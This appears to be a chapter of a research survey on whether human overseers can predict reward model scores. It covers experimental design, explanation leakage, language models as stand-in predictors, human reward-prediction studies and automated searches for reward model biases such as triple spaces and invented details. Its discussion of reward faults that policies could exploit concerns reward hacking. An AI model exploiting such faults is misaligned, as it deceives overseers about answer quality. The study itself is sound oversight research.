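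Confidence should be measured separately from accuracy because it can rise while accuracy barely changes. When Hong and Roth showed people explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. A Brier score can't be calculated from these ratings because we don't know what probability a 4 stands for. If people had been 90% confident in every answer, their Brier score at 63.4% accuracy would be 0.30, which is worse than if they had reported 50% confidence each time. An overseer whose confidence rose this way would be less likely to double-check a score and hardly better at predicting it.

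### Comparing predictions with the person's own preference

A person who knows nothing about the reward can still do well at predicting which response it ranks higher by picking the one she prefers, except where the reward is faulty. The test should therefore compare her accuracy with how often her own preference matches the reward's ranking. Comparing it with chance would overstate her knowledge of the reward.

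It is useful here to ask people separately which response is better and which will score higher. Answering one question may influence the answer to the other, so it would help to ask them in separate sessions or vary the order.

Suppose an auditor for the charity identifies the better response in 85% of pairs. Her preference then matches the signal on 85% of sound pairs and 15% of faulty ones. She has also studied the reward model and learned something about how it tends to favor section numbers, so she correctly predicts the signal on 60% of faulty pairs.

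| | Sound pairs | Faulty pairs | Half sound, half faulty | Random pairs, 5% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her preference matches the signal | 85% | 15% | 50% | 81.5% |
| Her prediction matches the signal | 85% | 60% | 72.5% | 83.75% |
| Gain | 0 points | 45 points | 22.5 points | 2.25 points |

She scores 83.75% on random pairs, nearly all of it from recognizing good advice. What she learned about the reward model adds 2.25 points to that score, and would add 22.5 if half the pairs were faulty.

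Someone who shares the annotators' blind spots would also prefer the answers with invented statutes, so she would predict the faulty pairs correctly without having learned anything. Her accuracy would be high, but her gain would be close to zero.

A gain of 5 points means more when the baseline is 90% than when it is 50%. Mayne and colleagues deal with this by dividing the gain by the room left for improvement. In their tests, the baseline is a predictor's accuracy without an explanation. With the person's own preference as the baseline instead, the measure is

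$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{a - b}{c - b}$$

where *a* is the accuracy of her predictions, *b* is the accuracy of her preferences, and *c* is the highest accuracy anyone could reach, which Mayne and colleagues set at 100%. The auditor's normalised gain is 45% on the half-and-half set and 12% on random pairs. The figure becomes unstable when the baseline is close to the maximum, because small errors are then divided by a small number.

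### Why nobody can predict a noisy grader perfectly

A reward model gives the same response the same score each time, so a perfect predictor could get every pair right. A grader usually samples its verdicts, so it may rank the same two responses differently on two runs. If it ranks response A higher in 80% of runs, the best prediction is A, which will be wrong 20% of the time.

The ceiling for the whole test is how often the grader gives its more common verdict on each pair, averaged over all pairs. If the grader is perfectly consistent on half the pairs and splits 70 to 30 on the rest, the ceiling is 85%. A person who scores 75% has then done much better than she appears to have. Using 85% as *c* in the formula corrects for this.

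Mayne and colleagues estimated such a ceiling by sampling two models' answers many times and calculating how well a predictor would do if it always knew the most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible normalised gain was 77.8%, and the actual gain from explanations was 35.6%. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounted for less than half of the shortfall from 100% in both cases.

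With only a few repeated runs, this method overestimates the ceiling. If a grader chooses between two responses at random, with equal probability, at least two of three runs will always agree, and the majority verdict will account for 75% of the runs on average. The pair would look fairly predictable when it is not. One solution is to find the grader's usual verdict from some runs and measure how often other runs match it.

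### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose a person predicts 75 of 100 random pairs correctly. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{100}} \approx 0.085$$

or about 8.5 points, so her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 84%. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the margin.

Comparing two conditions takes many more. Suppose people are right 75% of the time without a rubric and 80% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, an experimenter needs

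$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.80 \times 0.20)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

pairs in each condition. If the same people predict the same pairs both times, the number can be smaller, because only the changed answers matter. For example, if the rubric corrects 10% of answers and spoils 5%, about 470 pairs are enough.

These figures treat every answer as independent, which is too optimistic when a few people each give many answers, because some people are better at the task than others. If 20 people each judge 50 pairs and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the 1,000 answers give only as much information as about 290 independent ones, and the margin grows from 2.7 points to 5. Recruiting more people therefore helps more than giving the same people more pairs.

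*Evaluating Explainable AI* collected 2,166 responses and split them among five explanation methods and two kinds of data. The margins of error, allowing for variation among both people and items, ranged from about 9 to 13 points. Only one combination showed a clear benefit. LIME, which lists the features that counted for and against an output, produced a gain of 11 points on data about people's incomes. The other methods may have helped too, but by less than the experiment could detect.

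Rare faults are an even bigger problem. If a fault appears in 1% of pairs, a random sample of 100 pairs has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no example of it. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one, but a single example is almost no evidence of how well people predict such cases. Collecting 100 examples by random sampling would take about 10,000 pairs.

An experimenter interested in faults therefore has to look for faulty pairs and include many of them, because a random sample may contain too few. In the auditor's case, detecting the 2.25-point gain on random pairs would take about 4,450 pairs per condition, while detecting the gain on the half-and-half set would take about 70. *Evaluating Explainable AI* similarly used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs so that participants couldn't succeed by always giving the true answer. The experimenter should report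 accuracy on sound and faulty pairs separately. To estimate accuracy in everyday use, she can weight the two results by how common each kind of pair is.

Selecting pairs deliberately has drawbacks. Somebody must first judge the pairs by the intended standard, which at the charity means paying a lawyer to look up citations. People who know that half the pairs are faulty will also be more suspicious than they would be at work. A more serious limitation is that the test can only include faults that somebody has found. Contrast pairs cover features that people already suspect, and a trial policy's responses may reveal others, but people who score high may still miss faults that the test leaves out.

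### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can make people's predictions more accurate without teaching them how the reward works. Suppose people must predict whether a response to the tenant will score highly, and the explanation reads "this answer is authoritative and well supported". They will correctly say yes because the explanation leaks the answer, but they still won't know that section numbers are responsible for the high score.

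Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, developed a correction for this. They first check whether a predictor can name the output from the explanation alone, without seeing the input. If so, they count the explanation as leaking. They then work out how much explanations improve accuracy for the leaking and non-leaking items separately, and take the plain average of the two:

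$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose 80 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 20 points, while 20 don't leak and lower it by 10. The overall gain is 14 points, but the adjusted score is 5 because it gives the two groups equal weight. In one test, predictors who saw a model's explanations were right 94% of the time, but the adjusted score was −16 because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead them.

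An explanation that leaks can still be good. Hase and colleagues estimated that 85% of the human-written explanations in one dataset leaked, and 97% in another. But leaking makes accuracy on the explained item poor evidence of understanding, which is another reason to test people on different responses.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* showed, using language models as predictors, that hiding the names of the possible outputs doesn't prevent leaks. The study replaced labels such as "surgeon" with "Class_0" so that predictors would have to learn from the explanations. A dummy explanation that only linked Class_0 to the word "surgeon" still beat every real explanation method, despite containing no information about how the classifier worked. A test of reward explanations could include a similar dummy, such as a sentence that praises the winning response in general terms. If the real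 explanations do no better, they may only be leaking which response won.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Because human experiments are slow and expensive, researchers increasingly use language models as the predictors. The results show what a model can do with an explanation, but it is doubtful how far they apply to people.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, the September 2026 study that introduced the dummy explanation, also found that language models can largely bypass the explanations when they predict a classifier's outputs. It used four language models with up to about 15 billion parameters to predict the outputs of text classifiers, including one that reads a short biography and names the person's occupation. The classifier had got half the test items wrong, so always giving the true label would score 0.5. With only a description of the task and the possible labels,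 the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To do that, they had to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without having seen any of its outputs.

Adding explanations changed few of the simulators' predictions. For the label "dentist", one method gave words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the label, and another gave "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it. The average score was 0.712 with either method. Telling the simulators to imitate the classifier, even where they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores. The researchers concluded that the simulators mostly solved the task themselves, although explanations helped more when the labels were hard to tell apart, as with "anger" and "annoyance". Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might use explanations more.

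A language model that predicts a reward can take the same shortcut by choosing the response it would prefer. If its training resembled the reward model's, it may also make the same mistakes, and could then do well even on faulty pairs without any information about the reward. The experimenter should therefore record the language model's own preferences as a baseline, as with a person.

Hong and Roth's January 2026 study compared language models with people more directly. Explanations raised the average accuracy of a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about 30 points and that of a stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15. The 28 people improved by 2 points. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. The language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to guess every time. In one condition, explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy from 48% to 81%,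 but they also raised the share of questions it attempted from 57% to 91%. On the questions it attempted, its accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%.

The models' predictions also often differed from the people's. The two groups gave the same yes-or-no answer to about 60% of the questions they both answered, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing. The people's 2-point gain is based on about 700 predictions in each round. If those predictions were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that explanations helped people.

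Hase and colleagues found a closer but still modest match when three of them made the predictions on 600 items. Their judgements of which explanations leaked correlated at 0.53 with the language model's. The correlation was 0.29 for whether an explanation helped on a given item. The explanation improved the model's predictions on 159 items, and it also improved the human predictor's on only 50 of those.

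Even a real improvement in prediction may have little to do with the particular model being explained. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested how well a language model could predict Llama-3-8B's answers. Seeing Llama's written reasoning improved its predictions by 24.0 points. The same reasoning improved its predictions of two other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so most of the benefit came from information about the questions. Mayne and colleagues likewise found that models' explanations of their own answers beat other models' explanations by only 2 to 4 points of normalised gain. A test of reward explanations therefore needs a group that gets an explanation of a different reward signal. If that group improves as much as the group given the correct explanation, people are learning about good answers in general.

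Explanations that help on average can also mislead in some cases. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, using five other language models as predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, but between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five to the wrong answer. An overseer misled in this way would be confidently wrong about the reward, so experimenters should report how many correct predictions the explanations make wrong, as well as how many wrong predictions they correct.

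Language models are still useful for preparing a human experiment. They can search thousands of pairs for ones that are too easy and flag explanations that leak the answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider tests without people most appropriate once human experiments have validated the substitute. For reward prediction, that would mean comparing people's and language models' predictions on the same pairs. This check will still be necessary with more capable models, because a model that predicted every score correctly would show that the information was available, but not that a person could use it.

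## How well people have predicted rewards in experiments

No published experiment appears to have tested how well people predict the scores of a trained language reward model or a grader. The closest evidence comes mostly from games and robots, where the reward is a few numbers attached to things a person can see. People did very well in the simplest settings and much worse in more complicated ones. Experts who had written a reward often wrongly predicted the behaviour it would produce.

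### Reading a reward and recognising the behaviour

The best results come from *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), which compared two ways of telling a machine what to do. A goal lists the facts that should be true at the end. A reward is a table of points for taking an action while some fact is true, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding a suitcase. Fifteen people, recruited online, read a goal or a reward and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. Each person did this for a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to keep its battery charged.

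Participants picked the right video 93% of the time from goals and 91% of the time from rewards, while guessing would have given 33%. The 91% comes from 41 right answers out of 45, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%, or in an even wider range because each person gave three of the answers. Most participants still said that rewards were harder to predict from.

Other participants did the reverse. They watched a video and wrote a goal and a reward that would produce the behaviour in it.

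| Task | People | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the matching video | 15 | 93% | 91% |
| Writing the goal or reward | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Writing it after videos that marked when facts became false | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Writing it for the suitcase robot only, with points for facts and none for actions | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The usual mistake in writing goals was to list something that was true only temporarily. For example, people listed the robot holding the suitcase, even though it had put the suitcase down by the end. In the main study, people took about two and a half minutes on average to write a reward and under a minute and a half to write a goal.

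The gap between 91% and 47% has several possible causes, since different people did the two tasks and choosing from three videos is easier than starting from nothing. The gap still matters for oversight because anticipating reward hacks is more like the writing task. An overseer has to think of the bad behaviour herself, without a list of three candidates that includes it.

The 91% may also overstate how well people understood the rewards. Every reward in the prediction task was correct, so a participant could do well by picking the video in which the machine did something sensible. There was no comparison group that chose videos without seeing the reward. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and point out that the worlds were very simple, with six or seven facts, four or five actions and no randomness.

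### Describing an agent and predicting it

An older and larger experiment used a harder task. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, brought 124 people without any AI training into a laboratory to watch an agent play a simple war game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent chose which of four areas of the map to attack. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies suffered damage. For each area, it estimated the future points of six types, such as points for destroying an enemy fort, and it attacked the area with the highest total. Predicting its move therefore meant predicting which area it would score highest, although the scores were the agent's own estimates of future reward and could be wrong.

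The participants were split between four conditions:

- One group saw only the game, the agent's moves and the score.
- Another also saw reward bars, which showed the agent's estimate for each type of points.
- Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game picture that most affected the estimates.
- The last group saw both the bars and the maps.

All participants predicted each move before seeing the explanation for it, so an explanation could only help them predict later moves. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against a list of concepts, such as the agent trying to maximise its score.

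Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did significantly better than people who had not. The same comparison for saliency maps fell just short of significance.

The predictions showed no such clear benefit. Accuracy depended mainly on which decision people were predicting, and no group improved during the session. On four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right. On others, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. When the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of saving an ally, 77% of participants got it wrong. When it attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, everyone who saw only the reward bars got it wrong.

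Explanations sometimes seemed to make people's predictions worse. On three decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with none was the most accurate. On one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. In a longer account of the experiment, Anderson (2020) adds that people who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental effort than people who saw only saliency maps.

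The agent also wrongly expected heavy penalties for hitting its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. During training it had sometimes made random moves, some of which hit allies, and its estimates still included those losses after the random moves had stopped. Eight participants described this fault, and all eight had seen the reward bars, which suggests the bars made it visible. But most of the roughly sixty people who saw the bars did not mention it. Noticing this fault is only roughly comparable to finding one in a reward signal, because the fault was in the agent's forecasts, and the points were as the designers intended.

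### Rewards with more features

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports experiments of the kind Sanneman and Shah had planned in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*. They compared many ways of explaining a reward function and varied how many features the function had. They used a set of tests to measure what people understood, and also measured their workload.

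When a reward had more features, people understood it less well and found it more work. Giving people the reward information directly was effective at every level of complexity, but giving them all or nearly all of it was also associated with a higher workload. Abstractions, which simplify the reward, were the next most effective. For complex rewards, they were associated with a lower workload, and people rated them better.

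*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) describes the same trade-off across a wider series of experiments, including some in which people had to deal with several tasks at once or several robots. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (Sanneman and Tucker, 2023) similarly found that people understood less as abstractions became more distorted and worked harder as the abstractions became more complex.

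In the thesis, Sanneman also tested four measures of how well a person understands a reward, meaning how well their idea of it matches the agent's. A statistical analysis found two components behind these measures: whether the person has the right features and weights, and whether they expect the right behaviour.

Knowing roughly what a robot's reward is may not be enough to predict its behavior. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step and 2 more for every muddy square. It can take a four-step path with two muddy squares and lose 8 points, or a dry seven-step path and lose 7, so it takes the dry path. If the penalty for mud were 1.2 points instead, the robot would lose only 6.4 points on the muddy path and would take it. Someone who knows only that the penalty for mud is larger than the penalty for a step is right in both cases but can't predict which path the robot will take in either.

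### Experts predicting their own rewards

A person who writes a reward has all the direct information about it. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, as they designed a reward for an agent in a small grid. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry.

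Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. They had an hour and could train agents to test their choices. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been enough, but 97% tried a more complicated one.

The researchers then computed the best behaviour under each submitted reward and checked whether it was also the best for the real task, wherever the food and water were. For 53% of the participants, it was not. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

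One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it should get 1, and being both is worst, so it should get −1. Being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty got −0.35. This sounds sensible, but the best behaviour under it is to stay by the water and drink for the rest of the episode. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the grid that this participant used. The walk there earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points, each meal earns 1, and the walk back, hungry and thirsty, costs 9. Staying by the water earns about 0.3 per step, if we ignore occasional thirst there. With *n* meals, the trip is worthwhile only if

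$$2.7 + n - 9 > 0.3\,(n + 18)$$

which requires 17 meals. On average the agent gets thirsty after ten steps, and it spends nine of them walking.

Booth and colleagues trace the faulty rewards mainly to participants judging how good each state was by itself, which 83% of them did. Training maximises the sum of rewards over time, but only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up. These experts could predict the score of every state exactly, because they had chosen it, yet more than half chose rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour. Some may have cared less about the hardest layouts than the researchers did, since a $10 bonus depended on how well their agent performed when the researchers trained it.

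Many participants also fitted the reward too closely to the algorithm they were using. The researchers looked at the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easiest layouts. They retrained agents on all of these people's rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, a reward they had discarded did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. In one case, the discarded reward led to about 138,000 steps without hunger over the whole of training, compared with about 1,000 for the final reward with the same algorithm.

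Separate computer experiments found that, even in a grid of sixteen squares, the same reward could work well or badly depending on how much weight the agent gave to future rewards. Reading the reward is therefore not always enough to predict what an agent will learn from it.

### What people attend to when an explanation names a feature

In the studies so far, explanations helped some people and overloaded others, and they can also change what people pay attention to. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people taught a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee across a table by moving the arm with their hands. The arm was supposed to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and from people. In each task, the robot's learned reward was unclear about one of these four features.

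Every participant taught the robot under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first made the movement that scored highest under its current reward. In the third, an experimenter read out a sentence naming the unclear feature, such as distance to the laptop.

People overwhelmingly reported concentrating on the feature when the sentence named it, but often concentrated on the wrong one when they had only watched the robot's movement. They knew all four aims and still often misjudged which one the robot had failed to learn, which is limited evidence that a reward's faults are hard to work out from behaviour.

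Participants were also less consistent on the other features when the sentence named one. Each unnamed feature varied 1.1 to 3.4 times as much as it did after a plain request. For example, when the sentence named distance to people, the distance participants kept from the laptop varied over three times as much. However, the instructions had told participants to focus on just what the robot didn't understand, so the experiment doesn't show that people neglect other features when they are free to look at everything.

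An overseer could easily get a similar instruction. If the housing charity tells its reviewers to watch for the reward model favouring section numbers, they may check every citation and miss that the model also favours long answers.

Participants understood even the named feature differently. Some thought the robot needed to learn a safe working distance from the laptop, and others thought it should stay as far away as possible, so their demonstrations conflicted. Demonstrations given after an explanation slightly improved the robot's reward, while those from the other two conditions made it slightly worse. Most of this advantage came from the learning algorithm, which gave more weight to the feature people had been told to focus on. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

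### Predicting preferences between texts

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* describes the closest language experiment with human participants. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acted as reward models, choosing the better of two replies to a post and explaining the choice. Crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test read an explanation and judged what, if anything, it implied about the model's choice in a related case.

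The workers often disagreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.265, compared with 0.504 on yes-or-no questions about facts. Disagreement limits people's accuracy, because two people who pick different replies can't both be right. If two overseers disagree on 40% of pairs, their average accuracy can't be higher than 80%.

This experiment differs substantially from a test of reward models, because GPT-4 can explain its choice in words and a conventional reward model can't. Hong and Roth's participants were told to guess the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong. With explanations, they reached only about 63%, far below the 91% in *Goals vs. Rewards*. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but participants in *Goals vs. Rewards* were shown the actual rule, while Hong and Roth's had to infer one from text.

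Recent work on trained reward models has concentrated on producing explanations. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe what three reward models score highly, and reported a "preference prediction accuracy" of 82% to 92%. This figure measures the quality of the descriptions, not how well a person who read them would predict the reward models' preferences.

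### From small worlds to free text

People's success at reading explicit rules should extend to some language rewards, such as a unit test with a few conditions or the museum curator's demand for exactly five artifacts, because these are much like the tables of points in *Goals vs. Rewards*. That success probably won't extend to the curator's "sense of intrigue", which is harder to agree on than whether a robot is holding a suitcase.

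The most effective explanation in Sanneman and Shah's experiments was the reward itself, which they could give people because they had a list of its features and weights. A reward model has no such list, so an overseer gets something closer to an abstraction, which somebody has to infer from the model's scores. Sanneman and Shah could also compare their abstractions with the true reward, which nobody can do for a reward model. Their results therefore probably overstate how well abstractions would help people predict rewards for language models.

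People will probably also understand a language reward less well the more features it has, because the same limits on memory and attention apply. How much less is unknown. People don't agree on how many features a text has, and those features tend to occur together. For example, longer answers usually contain more citations, so a person who sees that long answers get higher rewards may not know whether the length or the citations are responsible.

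Booth and colleagues' experts made a mistake about how rewards add up. It applies mainly to AI agents that earn rewards at many steps, but someone writing a rubric could make a similar mistake by weighing each item separately. If a correct deadline earns 3 points and five minor courtesies earn 1 point each, a polite answer with the wrong deadline beats a blunt one with the right deadline by 5 to 3. Their finding that rewards worked in easy layouts and failed in hard ones seems even more relevant to language. They could test every layout because there were only twelve, but nobody can compute the best possible response to a prompt to see what a reward model favours.

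People have an advantage with text because they have been judging answers to questions all their lives. On ordinary pairs of responses, they may well predict more accurately than participants did in the war game, but much of that accuracy would come from their own preferences. Participants in the war game did worst when the agent's choice went against their intuitions. This suggests that people would struggle to predict a misspecified reward model's errors, which are often counterintuitive too, such as scoring a false answer above a true one.

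A wrong prediction can still be useful if the surprise leads the person to the fault. Participants in the war game saw the agent's actual move straight after each prediction and were often surprised, but only eight of the 124 described the fault in its estimates. The researchers had asked them how the agent made its decisions, not what was wrong with it, so an overseer who is looking for faults might do better.

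## Finding out what a learned reward model favours

To describe a learned reward model, someone has to infer from its scores which features it favours and then check whether the description is right.

### Early methods

The first attempts dealt with games and simple simulations. Michaud and colleagues examined the grid in which their network had learned the wrong rule, and also used saliency maps to examine learned rewards for two Atari games. In Breakout the map highlighted the ball, which makes sense. In Seaquest it highlighted the score display, which changes when the player scores, so the network could get the reward right by detecting a change in the digits.

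Hiding the display made the network's outputs much noisier. A policy trained on the noisy outputs still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. Saliency maps are poor at showing which changes in a reward model's outputs matter to a policy. Doubling every reward changes all the outputs but not the best behaviour, while swapping the rewards for the two best outcomes may barely change the outputs but completely alter the behaviour.

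Jenner and Gleave made use of this in 2022, in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*. Since many different rewards lead to the same best behaviour, they looked for an equivalent reward that was simpler to read. One standard way to produce equivalents is

$$R'(s, s') = R(s, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *s* and *s′* are the situations before and after a step, γ is the weight the agent gives to the future, and Φ assigns any number we choose to each situation. Suppose a robot gains 1 point for each step towards a door, loses 1 for each step away, and gets 10 more for arriving. If γ is 1 and Φ is the distance to the door, the points for walking cancel out, leaving only the 10 points for arriving.

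In 2024, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert proposed explaining a reward with counterfactual trajectories. They showed a stretch of an agent's behaviour beside an altered version and gave the reward for each. They tested the explanations on a neural network instead of a person, and its predictions of the reward for new behaviour became more accurate, though far from perfect.

Scores for text are harder to explain with a map. A map of the tenant's answer could show that the score depends on the words "section 21", but not whether the reward model responds to citations, numbers or a formal tone. Altered versions of the text are more useful, and most recent work on language reward models relies on them.

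### Scoring every one-word answer

If answers are short enough, researchers can test them all. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models each score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment that a language model handles as one unit, and each of these models has about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

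One model gave some of its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder". Few people would have predicted that it would score "pathologist" near the bottom, next to "killers". The study also found systematically low scores for references to Black people, Jews and gay people. The study suggests that training for harmlessness may be responsible, perhaps because such words appeared mostly in hateful responses that annotators rejected.

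The rankings differed sharply even between reward models from the same developer. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced some similar differences to the language models that developers had built the reward models from. An overseer therefore can't assume that a description of one reward model fits another. Scores also depended on the wording of the question, varying more among positive words with the original question and more among negative words with a negative question.

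This is the only exhaustive method here, but it covers only one-token answers. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers, so for whole responses researchers have to choose what to look for.

### A search for faults

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to do the choosing. Their method needs only the reward model's scores, so an outside auditor could use it. They ran it separately on 20 topics, such as Python debugging, medical advice and the meaning of dreams. For each topic it works as follows:

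1. Six open language models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model compares the answers to each prompt and proposes features that might explain the scores. The researchers reversed the scores it saw, so that it would look for what made answers worse and be more likely to propose undesirable features.
2. A rewriting model adds each proposed feature to existing responses and changes as little else as it can, which produces contrast pairs. The reward model scores both versions, and a grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one.
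3. The search keeps the features with the best combinations of a higher reward and a lower opinion from the grader. A language model writes four variations of each, and the measuring starts again. Over five rounds, the search tries about 320 features.
4. The survivors face new prompts and rewriting models from three different companies. The researchers then remove duplicates and anything that people would not find undesirable, and run a final test on prompts that no earlier step has used.

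Two averages decide whether a feature *A* counts as a fault:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[R(x, y^{i}_{A=1}) - R(x, y^{i}_{A=0})\big]$$

$$J(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\; J(x, y^{i}_{A=1}, y^{i}_{A=0})$$

*R(A)* is the average change in reward when a response to prompt *x* gains feature *A*. *J(A)* is how often the grader picks the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. A feature is a fault if *R(A)* is above 0 and *J(A)* is below 0.5. A positive *R(A)* alone doesn't show a fault, because a good feature, such as a correct deadline, should also raise the reward.

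Suppose the housing charity tests invented section numbers on four contrast pairs. The reward rises by 0.8, 1.1 and 0.7 in three pairs and falls by 0.2 in the fourth, so *R(A)* is 0.6. The grader picks the version with the invented number in only one pair, so *J(A)* is 0.25, and the feature counts as a fault. Someone who used this finding to predict the four rankings would get one wrong.

### Triple spaces and invented details

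Wang and colleagues applied the search to Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The search produced 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics. In the final test, 10 candidates significantly raised the reward and significantly reduced the grader's approval.

One of the 10 faults was suggesting that users who wanted a conspiracy theory confirmed see a mental health professional if the topic was distressing them. This raised the reward by 2.5 to 3.2 points, depending on which model did the rewriting. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 points, but this didn't count as a fault because the grader showed no preference either way.

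The strangest finding was that the reward model favoured three spaces between words. It came from the topic of political opinions, and the search reached it in stages:

| Round | Feature | Average change in reward | How often the grader picked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
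| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The discovery began by luck, when one of the sampled responses contained a typo. The first two features lowered the reward, so neither was a fault. They probably stayed in the search because the grader so rarely picked responses containing them. A variation on doubled words then led to extra spaces. In the final test, triple spaces raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, but the grader picked the spaced-out version only 2% of the time.

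Wang and colleagues then measured the effect of triple spaces on all 20 topics. Triple spaces raised the reward by 2.4 points in replies about conspiracy theories, but lowered it by 2.2 in answers about Python and by 3.7 in workplace emails. The average effect was only 0.07 points, so a search that mixed all the topics together could easily have found nothing. An overseer who believed that triple spaces raise the reward would be wrong about seven of the topics.

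The reward for other features also depends on the topic. The same reward model favoured lists in how-to guides but not in general. *BiasReducer* (2026) treats this variation as a general problem and chooses its corrections to a reward model for each new dataset.

Another finding resembles the housing charity's problem. The search found that, on questions about events that never happened, the reward model favoured answers containing a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. The researchers suspected a wider fault, so they wrote and tested their own description, which covered any specific invented detail that wasn't obviously wrong. Such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the grader picked the answers containing them only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 points corresponds to a predicted 93% chance that an annotator would choose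 the answer with the invented details.

The search had therefore found a real fault, but the description of it was too narrow. An overseer who read only about quotations from officials would have had no reason to expect a high score for an invented statistic.

The contrast pairs are also imperfect. In ideas for TikTok videos, replacing short, punchy lines with long paragraphs raised the reward by 6.4 points when one model did the rewriting, but by only 0.3 and 1.0 when the other two did. The first model had presumably changed something else as well. This candidate failed the final test, which required an effect with at least two of the three models. Wang and colleagues checked the surviving features by hand, but all the measured preferences came from the grader, so the percentages are not direct evidence of what people prefer.

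### Explaining one ranking at a time

He and colleagues built RewardExplainer, a language model that takes two responses and explains why one scored higher. They first trained it to imitate explanations by GPT-4o. It then wrote several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers tested each explanation with two edits. They added the feature it named to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the reward, and removed the feature from the higher-scoring response, which should lower it. They then trained RewardExplainer further to prefer explanations that passed both tests.

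Using both directions guards against edits that would improve almost any response, but not against edits that change more than the intended feature. In one example, the prompt was "Why can cattle fly?" and the feature was answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response was muddled and mentioned cattle having wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its reward from 0.3 to 3.0, but some of the gain may have come from the new sentence also making the answer clearer about the facts.

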